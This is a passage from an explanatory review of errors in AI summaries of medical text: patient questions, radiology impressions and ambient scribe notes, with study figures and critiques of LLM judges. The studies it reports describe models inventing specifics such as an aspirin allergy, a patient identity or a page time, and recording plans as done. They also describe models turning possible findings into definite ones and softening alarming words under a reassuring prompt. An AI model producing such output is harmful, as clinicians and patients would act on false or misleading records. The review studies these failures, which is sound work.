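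$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{summary facts that the message supports}}{\text{all facts in the summary}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{message facts that the summary covers}}{\text{all facts in the message}}$$

Suppose the parent's message contains three facts: the child is eight months old, is vomiting, and vomits constantly. A summary with all three scores 1 for both faithfulness and coverage. "What are the treatments for vomiting?" also scores 1 for faithfulness, but only 1/3 for coverage. Choosing a system by faithfulness alone therefore tends to favour vague questions, because leaving out facts doesn't lower that score.

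The vague question contains nothing false, but it could still be called unfaithful because most readers will assume the patient is an adult, which has much the same effect as stating a wrong age. Coverage doesn't show which omissions matter, since it gives the baby's age the same weight as any other fact. It seems best to count over-general summaries separately from false ones, and to count only those where the missing detail would change the answer.

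Leaving out low specificity lowers the pooled 2023 rate only slightly, from 47% to 45%. But if all eight low-specificity cases came from the 100 patients' questions, the rate for questions alone was 8%. The 2019 figures don't show how common low specificity was, because they combine a missing focus with a wrong one, and incomplete summaries with overlong ones.

Even 8% may be too low. In the vomiting example, the published evidence of the error is that the expert's summary mentions the baby. When the expert also leaves out a detail, as with the son's "bad thoughts", comparing the model's summary with the expert's won't reveal the omission.

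## What goes wrong in radiology summaries, and why do words of severity, place and certainty get lost?

Stock phrases are an even bigger problem in radiology than in patients' questions. Many scans are normal, and radiologists end those reports in nearly the same few words, which software learns. When a scan is abnormal, treatment can depend on one word in the findings, such as "mild" or "marked" for a swelling, or "possible" or "definite" for a pneumonia. Recent models seldom invent a disease when summarizing a radiology report, but they still lose many of these words.

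### How normal reports become a template

Much of the research on writing impressions uses MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. In *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization*, Trienes, Youssef and colleagues (2023) examined the 122,500 reports in the MIMIC-CXR training set. The findings averaged 56 tokens and the impressions 15, but the most common impressions had only four or five. Impressions this short are usually standard phrases for a normal result, such as "No evidence of acute findings".

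Many findings sections are standard text too. In 11.9% of the reports, the findings match another report's word for word. One text, which describes a normal heart outline, intact bones and no fluid or air around the lungs, occurs 1,141 times. The impression that most often accompanies it is "No acute intrathoracic process."

A model trained to make each reference summary probable will learn this pairing thoroughly. Trienes and colleagues suspect that models learn a "majority vote" and then respond too little when a report differs slightly from the usual one. If a radiologist writes the same normal sentences but adds one about a small effusion, almost every word of the findings still points to the standard impression, and the added sentence has to outweigh the rest. They did not test this idea, but it would explain the template error in Zhang and colleagues' study, where a model wrote that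 there was no acute process although the radiologist had reported an effusion.

The duplicates can also teach a model to add findings. Another normal text, with clear lungs and no effusion, occurs 1,033 times with 34 different impressions. One of the five most frequent is "Improving bibasilar atelectasis and decreasing bilateral effusions", which means there is less collapsed lung tissue and less fluid on both sides. The radiologist may have been comparing the scan with an older one, or may have pasted in the wrong findings. Either way, the findings don't support the impression, and a model trained on it can learn that unsupported additions are sometimes right.

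Models that write a report directly from an image also fall back on templates. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such models for CT scans with a fixed report that describes every scan as normal. Most of the models made a larger number of clinically significant errors than the fixed report, because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones. In *HalluCXR* (2026), chest X-ray models often invented common findings, such as fluid around the lung, and missed 71% of cases of pneumothorax, which is rarer. For *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a radiologist read 100 reports from another image model and kept finding the same stock sentences. Reading a scan is much harder than summarizing text, so these error rates don't apply to summaries. But any training method based on average success will favour a template that does this well on average.

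### Omitted findings and an invented page

Trienes and colleagues tested four transformer summarizers with about 80 to 220 million parameters, very small by current standards. Along with the findings, three of the summarizers received either key sentences or a graph of the medical terms as guidance. Senior medical students compared the summaries of 100 reports with the radiologists' impressions. Three students checked each summary, and the majority decided the result.

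| Difference from the radiologist's impression | Share of summaries (lowest to highest of the four systems) |
|---|---|
| No error | 14–22% |
| Leaves out a finding or interpretation | 43–52% |
| Adds a finding or interpretation | 44–57% |
| Leaves out a communication or a recommended next step | 16–19% |
| Adds a communication or a recommended next step | 3–8% |
| Adds a finding that contradicts the impression | 0–3% |
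| Gives a wrong location | 5–8% |
| Gives a wrong severity | 6–9% |

Most of the errors were in the choice of what to report. One likely cause is that the models weren't given the reason for the scan. That reason is in the report's background section, which researchers usually remove before training. When Trienes and colleagues put the section back, nearly all the automatic scores of the abstractive models improved.

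Radiologists often end an impression by recording that they telephoned a colleague. The findings don't mention the call, so a model can only leave it out or make one up. One system wrote that the referring physician "was paged at 4:45 p.m.", but the radiologist's impression mentioned no page. The summary also called the patient's hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung) new, when the impression described it as unchanged. Another summary gave 4:45 as the time of a telephone call for which the radiologist had recorded a different time, so the time may be a stock phrase. This kind of template error is dangerous because a reader may assume that someone has already warned the treating doctor.

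The low rate of contradictions is misleading because the students compared the summaries with the impression, which averaged only 18 tokens in this sample and so left little to contradict. When a program checked the added findings against the full findings section, it labelled 23–29% as contradictions and about a third as following from the findings. Additions that follow from the findings are faithful, even though the radiologist chose to leave them out of the impression. These shares are rough, since the program was only 78% accurate on a separate test.

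The figures for location and severity are rough too. The students were instructed to mark a severity error if the summary said "small" effusions and the impression gave no size, even though the findings might well have called them small. They also agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 for location and 0.41 for severity. (Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) Certainty had no category, but in their free comments the students noted nine changes of certainty, and 15 cases where only one of the two texts mentioned a limit of the examination, such as a poor portable X-ray.

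Larger models already did much better in 2023. In Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), *Clinical Text Summarization*, a preprint of the study on adapted models, five readers compared GPT-4's impressions of 100 radiology reports with the human ones. None of the readers judged the human impression more correct for any report. This test is easier than the students' comparison, because a summary can differ from the radiologist's in many ways without containing more false information.

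In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had radiologists rate impressions of 200 cancer CT scans without knowing who or what had written them. Average correctness ratings were between 2.80 and 2.88 out of 3 for the original radiologists, a general-purpose model and a model fine-tuned on the hospital's own reports. The general-purpose model's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the radiologists'. Several members of the team work for Rad AI, which sells the fine-tuned model. The independent radiologists agreed on correctness hardly more than by chance (alpha = 0.03), so the similar averages may hide real differences. A single rating for a whole impression also can't show whether a word such as "probable" was left out.

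### Changing one word at a time

The most detailed test of such words is *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, by Paschali, Aali and colleagues. It looks at a second round of summarizing, in which a model rewrites the radiologist's impression in plain language for the patient. The team changed words in the impression and checked whether the changes appeared in the patient's version.

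Software collected medical terms from 13,801 CT and MRI reports and proposed replacements that were related in meaning but not synonyms, such as "marked" for "mild" and "small" for "substantial". A radiologist checked the dictionary of 247 terms. The team then sampled 300 reports and made five edited versions of each. Three had terms substituted, with limits of one, four and 16 substitutions, and two had content removed, usually whole points. Six models summarized the original and edited versions with two different prompts, which gave 300 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 18,000 pairs of summaries.

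In one successful case, the original impression was "Mild gallbladder wall thickening, with no evidence of cholecystitis" (inflammation of the gallbladder). The edit changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence of" to "cannot exclude". Both changes appeared in the new patient summary, which described the thickening as severe and included inflammation as something the scan could not rule out.

To count failures, GPT-5 listed the differences between each pair of summaries, and a program searched the list for the planted changes. A change that wasn't on the list counted as a miss. The table gives the miss rates for the two models with the highest faithfulness scores.

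| Changed term | GPT-5-mini | Number of changes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All anatomy terms | 23.7% | 1,048 | 26.6% |
| All confidence terms | 22.3% | 382 | 19.6% |
| All descriptors | 21.2% | 1,558 | 23.6% |
| All disease terms | 8.1% | 1,256 | 11.7% |
| "suspicious" | 52.2% | 46 | 58.7% |
| "low" | 43.2% | 44 | not given |
| "adjacent" | 26.9% | 78 | 32.1% |
| "substantial" | 23.7% | 228 | 26.8% |

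Anatomy terms name body parts, so losing one is closer to an entity error, whereas most of the descriptors and confidence terms are modifiers. Both models missed these words about two or three times as often as they missed disease names.

"Suspicious" has the highest rate of the four single words. With only 46 cases, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5-mini is about 38% to 66%, but even the lower end is well above the average for descriptors. The study classes "suspicious" as a descriptor, though it works more like a word of certainty: a radiologist who calls a nodule "suspicious for malignancy" thinks it may well be cancer. Paschali and colleagues also single out "substantial", but its rate is close to the average for descriptors.

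In a typical failure, an edit changed the enlargement of lymph nodes near the right lung from "mild" to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", so the patient would not learn how enlarged they were. GPT-5 gave this summary full marks for faithfulness because that score covers only facts the edit didn't change. GPT-5-mini's faithfulness score of about 0.85 therefore doesn't account for the modifiers that model missed.

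Models' summaries reflected missing content much more reliably than substituted words. GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the change in 87–90% of cases when content was removed, compared with 39–40% when words were substituted. Another 42–43% partly reflected the substitutions. The comparison is a little unfair, since a summary of a report with 16 substitutions has to reflect all of them to count as fully reflecting the change.

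Length probably matters too. Across all the models, the odds of a faithful summary were more than four times higher for chest CT reports than for MRI reports. The team had picked the MRI reports with the longest impressions, which averaged 149 words, compared with 64 for the chest CTs.

### Why plain language loses degrees

Everyday language has fewer grades of certainty than radiology reports do. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 hedging phrases that each occurred more than ten times in one set of annotated reports. A summary for a patient has to cover the same range with a few words such as "may", "probably" and "can't rule out", so phrases that mean different things to a radiologist can end up with the same wording.

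Severity can also get lost because some technical nouns need an adjective just to be put into plain language. In the lymph-node example, "lymphadenopathy" means enlarged or abnormal lymph nodes. Stating the degree takes another modifier, as in "very enlarged lymph nodes", and a model writing short, simple sentences can easily leave it out.

"Suspicious" is harder still, because a faithful translation would have to mention cancer. The longer of the two prompts included instructions to avoid "unnecessarily alarming language" and to be "honest but reassuring where appropriate". The odds that a summary reflected the substituted words were 16% lower on average with this prompt than with the other, single-sentence prompt. The effect varied between models, and the misses also occurred with the short prompt, so a reassuring tone can explain only some of them.

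A model may also restore the word that best fits the context. Suppose an edit changes "mild" to "marked" in an impression that recommends no treatment or follow-up. The rest of the text still fits a mild finding. Because a model predicts each word from everything before it, that text can make "mild", or no severity word at all, more probable than "marked". The same error could occur in an unedited report when a finding is unusual for its context. But Paschali and colleagues don't report how often a model restored the old word and how often it only left out the new one, so their data can't show how common this is.

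### From possible to definite

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty in real, unaltered sentences. In one chest X-ray report, the radiologist gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, paraphrased this as a space due to COPD. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might treat a disease that the patient doesn't have.

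The team took 800 sentences from the findings sections of MIMIC-CXR and chose half of them because they contained a word of uncertainty. Five models either paraphrased each sentence or simplified it for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each rewrite with the original and rated between 12.5% and 38.3% of the rewrites as more or less certain, depending on the model and the task. Four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary reports, where fewer sentences contain a word of uncertainty.

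Four of the five models changed a sentence's certainty less often when simplifying it than when paraphrasing it. GPT-5.4-nano, for instance, changed the certainty of 12.5% of the sentences it simplified and 25.8% of those it paraphrased. A lack of everyday words may therefore explain lost degrees of severity better than it explains lost hedges. If it were the main reason for lost certainty, simplifying should have changed certainty more often than paraphrasing did.

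Another cause seems to be that the models' most probable wording is more confident than the source. Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always writes its most probable next token, increased the changes in certainty by 9–20%, and most of the additional changes made the text more certain. Van Veen and colleagues had chosen a low temperature for accuracy, but it may make models more likely to drop hedges.

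It isn't clear why confident wording should be more probable. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true. On scientific findings, they found no meaningful link between a model's position on a claim and the change in certainty. They suggest two other explanations, which they did not test. Models may pick up the style of a genre during training, such as the bold tone of science news, or the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, may reward decisive language. Earlier research on question answering found that human raters mark down answers that express uncertainty.

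Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of them, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 29.1%. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, changing the certainty of 19.0% compared with 11.1%.

Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after paraphrasing its own output four more times. The share with lowered certainty hardly changed. Hospital text can go through several rewrites, for example when one program drafts an impression, another summarizes it for the discharge letter and a third simplifies the letter for the patient.

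The rates were much lower for whole reports. When the models rewrote complete findings sections, each with at least one uncertain sentence, 2–5% of the matched sentences changed in certainty. Most sentences in a full report probably contain no hedge to lose. Belem and colleagues regard these figures as preliminary because they had not checked this version of their measure against human judgments. The single-sentence version also has a weak basis, because the people who compared certainty in the validation study agreed with each other only slightly (alpha about 0.25). GPT-5.4-mini's judgments were closer to their average than a typical person's were.

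A summary can also do harm by adding doubt that the radiologist did not express. Corbière and colleagues count any such hedge on a life-threatening finding as a full error, so "possible" pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) is wrong if the radiologist was sure. A clinician might wait for another test before treating a clot that the scan had already shown.

### Advice that nobody gave

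Paschali and colleagues also measured how often the summaries contained something new. After word substitutions, GPT-5 found hallucinations in these shares of the summaries:

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 28–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35–36% |
| MedGemma (27 billion parameters, trained on medical text) | 41–42% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 61–66% |
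| Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) | 61–71% |

The two ends of each range come from the two prompts. GPT-5-mini's rate fell to 14–18% when content was removed. Substitutions can make a report inconsistent, and a model may add an explanation to resolve the inconsistency. More substitutions also led to more hallucinations.

Follow-up advice made up 45 of the 100 hallucinations in the hand count. All the summaries in that count came from GPT-5-mini with the one-sentence prompt, which asked for a patient-friendly summary and didn't mention advice. The model probably added advice because health information for patients often ends by telling them what to do next. If so, many of the 45 cases are template errors, though the template comes from patient leaflets and websites rather than radiology reports. The added words of confidence may also come from the reassuring style of such material.

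Studies of unedited reports find much lower error rates. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies and found a rate of 7.2%. Most of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older than GPT-5-mini, so progress in models can't explain the lower rate. The edits in the stress test probably explain some of the difference. The standards for what counts as an error also differ, since a doctor looking for errors may well accept a harmless suggestion to see one's physician, or "enlarged" in place of "mildly enlarged".

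### How reliable are the miss rates?

Some of the planted changes produced reports that no radiologist would write. One substitution changed an embolus (a clot) to atelectasis, and another changed a measurement of 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm. With up to 16 changes in one impression, parts of the text may contradict each other. Paschali and colleagues included such cases deliberately, because dictation software and other models can also produce nonsense. But a model's dropping an impossible detail isn't strong evidence that it would drop a sensible one. Changes to words like "mild" and "possible" are more realistic, and the miss rates were high for these too.

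A recorded miss can also be GPT-5's own mistake. Even if the patient's summary correctly described "marked" swelling as "very large", the program recorded a miss unless GPT-5 connected this with the planted change and named the change in nearly the same words as the dictionary. GPT-5 also worked from a form that sorted every finding into one of five levels of certainty. If a planted change swapped two phrases from the same level, the difference could disappear before the comparison began. Both problems make the miss rates too high. MedGemma, as a second judge, gave a similar ranking, with disease terms among the least often missed, but it filled in the same form.

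In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had language models compare machine-written radiology reports with reference reports. With one widely used prompt, GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33 to 0.37 with those of experts, where 1 would mean the same ranking. LLM judges also tended to miscount omissions, which include the loss of severity words such as "marked".

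Two radiologists graded 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries by the same rules as GPT-5. Agreement between GPT-5 and the radiologists, measured as macro-F1, was 0.55–0.56, slightly higher than the 0.53 between the two radiologists. This might suggest that GPT-5 can stand in for a radiologist, but both figures are low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible label. Suppose two people each answer "yes" for a share $p$ of the summaries, without any regard to what the summaries contain. They will both say "yes" for a share $p^2$, so:

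$$F_1(\text{yes}) = \frac{2p^2}{p+p} = p, \qquad F_1(\text{no}) = 1-p, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{p+(1-p)}{2} = 0.5$$

The radiologists' agreement was 0.50 on whether a summary preserved certainty and 0.46 on hallucinations, about what random answers would give. They agreed more often on whether a summary reflected the planted changes, at 0.61, and GPT-5's agreement with them was 0.59–0.61. Chance agreement on this question would be only about 0.33, because it had three possible grades. The radiologists had a list of the changed words, which made the task easier, but the finding that summaries lose planted words still has much better support than the scores for certainty and hallucination.

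The scoring rules for certainty also had a gap. GPT-5's instructions described only increased certainty as a failure, so a summary that changed "probable" to "possible" could pass.

The hallucination rates in the table are probably too low. At least two of the three assessors found a hallucination in 63% of the summaries in their sample, whereas GPT-5 alone had found them in at most 30% of the summaries from the same model and prompt. GPT-5's instructions define a hallucination as a new clinical finding, so a recommendation to book another scan would not count. They also exclude anything that appears in the model's summary of the unedited report, so advice that the model adds to both summaries would not count either.

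## What goes wrong when consultations are turned into notes?

Radiologists write their findings for other doctors to read. In a consultation, much of what the patient or doctor says makes sense only with what the other has just said. A scribe has to work out from the conversation what the patient reported, what the doctor found and what they decided.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava et al., 2026) includes the transcript of a consultation with a man with burning stomach pain and a model's note of it. The doctor asks whether he has noticed blood in his stool or vomit, or black stools, and he answers, "No, nothing like that." The note has to list the symptoms he denied, although he named none of them. Its sentence about his ibuprofen has to combine two of his answers with the questions that prompted them.

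The model's note does this well but has smaller errors. The man says the pain sometimes wakes him at night, but the note records this as "frequently". He says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records 15 pack-years. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but he never says how much he smoked. The note also gives his age as 54, which nobody mentions in the transcript.

People also correct themselves mid-sentence when they speak, and a note should keep only the corrected version. Recordings have inaudible words, sometimes in the answer to an important question. Doctors move quickly between what has happened, what they can see and what they may do next, but a note has a separate place for each. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease and colleagues (2026) surveyed UK GPs, who were concerned about accuracy, especially in complex and multilingual consultations.

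### A count of errors in three scribes

Fox and colleagues searched for errors of almost every kind in notes from three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. In June and August 2026, they ran 142 consultations through the products, none of them from live care. In 57, UK clinicians talked to actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated US visits. The team wrote the remaining 40, including 30 with details that scribes tend to mishandle.

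Scribes B and C processed the recordings. Scribe A received a transcript and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats. One consultation has a note only from Scribe C, so the total is 565 notes. None of the products had access to a patient record.

Claude Opus 5 then read each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for any other errors. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute these, and GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 of the candidate errors, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one of them.

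The 618 findings include many duplicates, because several readings could turn up the same error. A model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method, which compared the wording of the descriptions, gave between 352 and 529. Duplicates don't affect the share of notes with an error.

Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 of hers. The samples also included 13 candidate errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them to be real. Either the panel rejects many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with any proposed error they are shown, and it is impossible to determine which from these samples.

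The rate also depends on the choice of consultations. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings, 28.3% for the US visits and about 17% for the consultations that the team wrote itself, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for any particular clinic. Scribe A had a rate of 21.3%, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but the comparison isn't fair because Scribe A worked from text and had no speech to recognize. Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation software, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need checking, but they have published every finding with the supporting lines of the transcript.

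### From missing allergies to invented examinations

Fox and colleagues sorted the findings into four classes from earlier research on scribes.

| Class | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output: something from the consultation, recorded incorrectly | 207 | 33.5% |
| Addition: something the consultation doesn't support | 181 | 29.3% |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% |
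| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% |

Wrong output corresponds roughly to intrinsic errors, and addition to extrinsic errors. Software also grouped findings with similar descriptions into 17 clusters. The table shows the six largest clusters and two smaller ones. The number of consultations matters more than the number of findings because one bad consultation can produce many findings.

| Cluster | Findings | Distinct errors, roughly | Consultations | Example |
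|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | The patient answers a question about allergies. The note lists a prescription but no allergy status. |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient called John Smith becomes a 32-year-old woman. |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor says that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis. The note has the advice but no diagnosis. |
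| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes August 9, 2026. |
| History written as examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | A note of a telephone call describes a physical examination. |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | not given | 11 | An ECG (a heart tracing) that the clinic still has to arrange appears as performed. |
| Alternatives recorded as prescriptions | 14 | not given | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions. |
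| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | The doctor mentions a thumb splint by mistake. The note says that the patient received it. |

Some notes leave out an allergy status that the patient gave, and one adds an allergy. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so a doctor who trusted this note might withhold it. In another consultation, the clinician allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gives 500 mg four times a day, half the maximum dose. Other notes in this cluster name the wrong drug.

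Most of the invented identities would probably disappear in a clinic where the scribe can read the patient's name and sex from the record. One patient's name is inaudible in the recording, and Scribe C's note calls the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. This wouldn't mislead anyone for long, but the aspirin allergy has the same cause. In both cases the scribe filled a gap in the recording with something specific. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes left such a gap open or marked it as unclear, so we don't know how typical this is.

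Invented dates are less clearly errors, because a scribe in a clinic knows the date of the visit and can legitimately work out what "yesterday" means. Excluding both these dates and invented identities lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. A related group of errors is harder to excuse. For example, a patient's "last December" became December 2025, even though that year didn't fit the patient's stated age.

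All the missing diagnoses come from Scribe A, in both of its formats. The omission looks like a decision about what the note should contain, and the vendor could probably fix it more easily than the other errors. It is still serious, because the next doctor sees advice and treatment without the reason for them.

The errors in telephone consultations are more worrying. Scribes B and C both recorded examinations that could not have taken place, by putting what the patient said in the section for what the doctor observed. Fox and colleagues did not test the cause, but a model may learn that clinical notes nearly always have an examination section and so tend to fill it with the nearest material available, such as the patient's own description of a rash. If so, the error resembles the template errors in radiology, except that the template is a heading instead of a sentence.

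Scribe C also misplaced a measurement and got the number wrong. A patient reported measuring their temperature at home as 37°C, but the note lists it as 13.7°C among the clinic's measurements.

Some smaller clusters show the same confusion about who did what. One clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that this clinician had given the advice. Others contain reversed denials or diseases attributed to the wrong relative. In one consultation the team wrote, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason for urgent contact, but the note linked it to booking a routine appointment.

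### Plans recorded as events

All three scribes recorded plans or options as facts, and the two clusters of these errors contain 46 findings. In the ECG case, the clinician meant to ask reception whether there was a free slot, but the scribe recorded that the clinic performed the ECG that day. A doctor reading the note later might look for a result that doesn't exist, or assume the result was normal because nobody mentioned it.

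In speech, often only small words such as "we'll", "if" or "maybe" distinguish a planned test from one that has been done. Notes tend to leave out verbs, so "ECG" on a line of its own could mean that someone has done one, ordered one or thought about it, and the reader has to guess from the heading above. A scribe that puts "ECG" under the wrong heading therefore changes its meaning. This is probably why the error is so common, though nobody has tested that explanation.

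The retracted splint is a similar case. The doctor proposes a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then says "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note includes "Thumb spica applied", and a second product made the same kind of mistake. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published lists of scribe errors. The scribe had not invented the device, since the doctor did mention it, and the researchers argue that it isn't an ordinary negation error either. It could count as an entity error in the terms used for the 2023 summaries, because the note has a splint in place of a brace. All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

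The same thing can happen with drugs in an emergency. When a hospital can't open a blocked heart artery, a doctor there phones a cardiologist elsewhere to arrange a transfer. The doctors who receive the patient may not have heard the call. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarize 31 of these calls from automatic transcripts. Several times, the referring doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary listed it as given. The paper doesn't give an exact count.

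A receiving team that believes the patient has already had a blood thinner may not give one. Wrenn and colleagues point out that this error is hard to catch from the summary alone. Nothing in the summary shows whether a nurse actually gave the drug, whereas a doctor can check a claim that the patient is stable against the blood pressure on the next line.

The prompt may have contributed to the errors. It had a heading for a list of "Medications administered" but none for drugs that the doctors were only discussing. It also required the number of minutes since the chest pain began, which a caller may never have mentioned. Seven of the 31 summaries contained a time that the model had inferred, and two put events in the wrong order. Speech recognition probably wasn't the main cause, since only 1.4% of the words were wrong in the six transcripts the team checked.

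The doctors who rated the summaries still gave them an average of 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy. That average is not very informative, because the doctors agreed only slightly with each other (weighted kappa of 0.19) and one wrong line about a drug hardly changes it. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 made the same kind of mistake with tests and prescriptions, and they were current products, whereas GPT-4o is now an old model.

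### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their results depend on the panel's instructions. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review every candidate again. Under the original instruction, it had to reject a candidate if it was uncertain or could at all defend rejecting it. Under the new one, it had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even on a minor or arguable point. The model, the texts and the settings stayed the same.

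| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error | Omissions among upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The strict instruction requires strong evidence before an error is upheld, so it favours the scribes. With the lenient instruction, Opus 5 upheld every candidate error that the panel had upheld and 889 more, which left almost every note with at least one upheld error. The choice of model mattered less than the instruction, but using GPT-5.5 alone would still have doubled the headline rate.

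The reviewers' instructions affect whether they uphold a candidate error much more for some kinds of error than for others. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the candidates about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A reviewer can check a dose by finding it in the transcript, but whether a misplaced sentence matters is subjective. Across the whole study, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidates about doses and measurements and 24.6% of those about invented content, compared with 6.1% for omissions and 4.5% for plans recorded as done. Plans recorded as done may therefore be a good deal more common than the two clusters suggest.

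Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a company that makes clinical documentation software, changed what counts as support for a statement. A model wrote notes from 100 transcripts, and an LLM judge checked each claim in the notes. In the first round, the judge flagged everything the transcript did not state explicitly. In the second, it accepted paraphrases, brand names in place of generic ones, standard phrases and any inference a trained clinician might reasonably make, and it could look up terms in a medical knowledge base. The mean hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

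The judge classified single claims, so these figures are probably the average share of each note's claims. Comparing them with the 31.3%, which is a share of notes, would be misleading. The test also changed several things at once, whereas Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction.

The first judge was clearly too literal. It rejected "emesis" because the man with stomach pain had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because he had used the brand name Zestril. The note also lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux, although his doctor never named a diagnosis. The second judge accepted both as reasonable inferences from his symptoms, which is more debatable. Most doctors would probably suspect the same conditions, but a reader will assume the list records what this doctor thought.

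The second judge also accepted a plan to consider a specialist referral, which the doctor had not mentioned, because guidelines recommend one if the symptoms persist. It accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that the man's vital signs were normal, although the transcript contains no vital signs. Like the invented examinations in the telephone notes, these additions are plausible, but nobody said them.

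The lenient definition may also leave real errors uncounted. Vachhani and colleagues list two claims that both judges rejected, a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the note they print. That note does contain other changes, such as "frequently" for "sometimes" and the unsupported pack-years, but Vachhani and colleagues don't include these among their examples of disputed or false claims. They also don't report whether the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims, although the judge's average was close to the human one.

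### Why audits disagree about omissions

Several earlier audits found that most of the errors scribes made were omissions. Fox and colleagues report that Biro and colleagues (2025) had residents read scripted visits to two products, and that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) found a share of 76% across five products, and Kernberg and colleagues (2024) found 86% in notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts. In the 2026 study, omissions made up only 23.1% of errors.

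Part of this difference comes from the strict panel, which upheld omissions a quarter as often as invented content. In a sample of 40 omissions the panel had rejected, a model judged that 17 were unimportant and 9 others didn't belong in that type of note. In another 10, the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A human auditor who expects an allergy under "Allergies" might well count it as missing if it appears only in the history.

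The experiment by Fox and colleagues doesn't fully support their suggestion that differences in method alone could explain the disagreement between audits. The omission share ranged only from 22% to 34% across the four standards, and omissions were 31% of the candidates Claude had proposed. A reviewer who upheld nearly all of those candidates could not reach an omission share of 54%.

The larger cause is probably how the studies searched for errors. Kernberg and colleagues' experts checked each note for every item on a list of key facts from the consultation, which is a reliable way to find omissions. In the 2026 study, only one of the eleven targeted readings looked for missing facts. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the effect of the search. The products also matter, since the two that Biro and colleagues tested were 29 points apart even though the same reviewers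 checked both.

The percentage of errors that are omissions is also a misleading measure of how much a scribe leaves out, because it depends on how many other errors the auditors find. If an audit finds ten omissions and two other errors, omissions make up 83% of the total. If a closer search finds 28 more errors of other kinds, that figure falls to 25%, even though the scribe has left out the same things.

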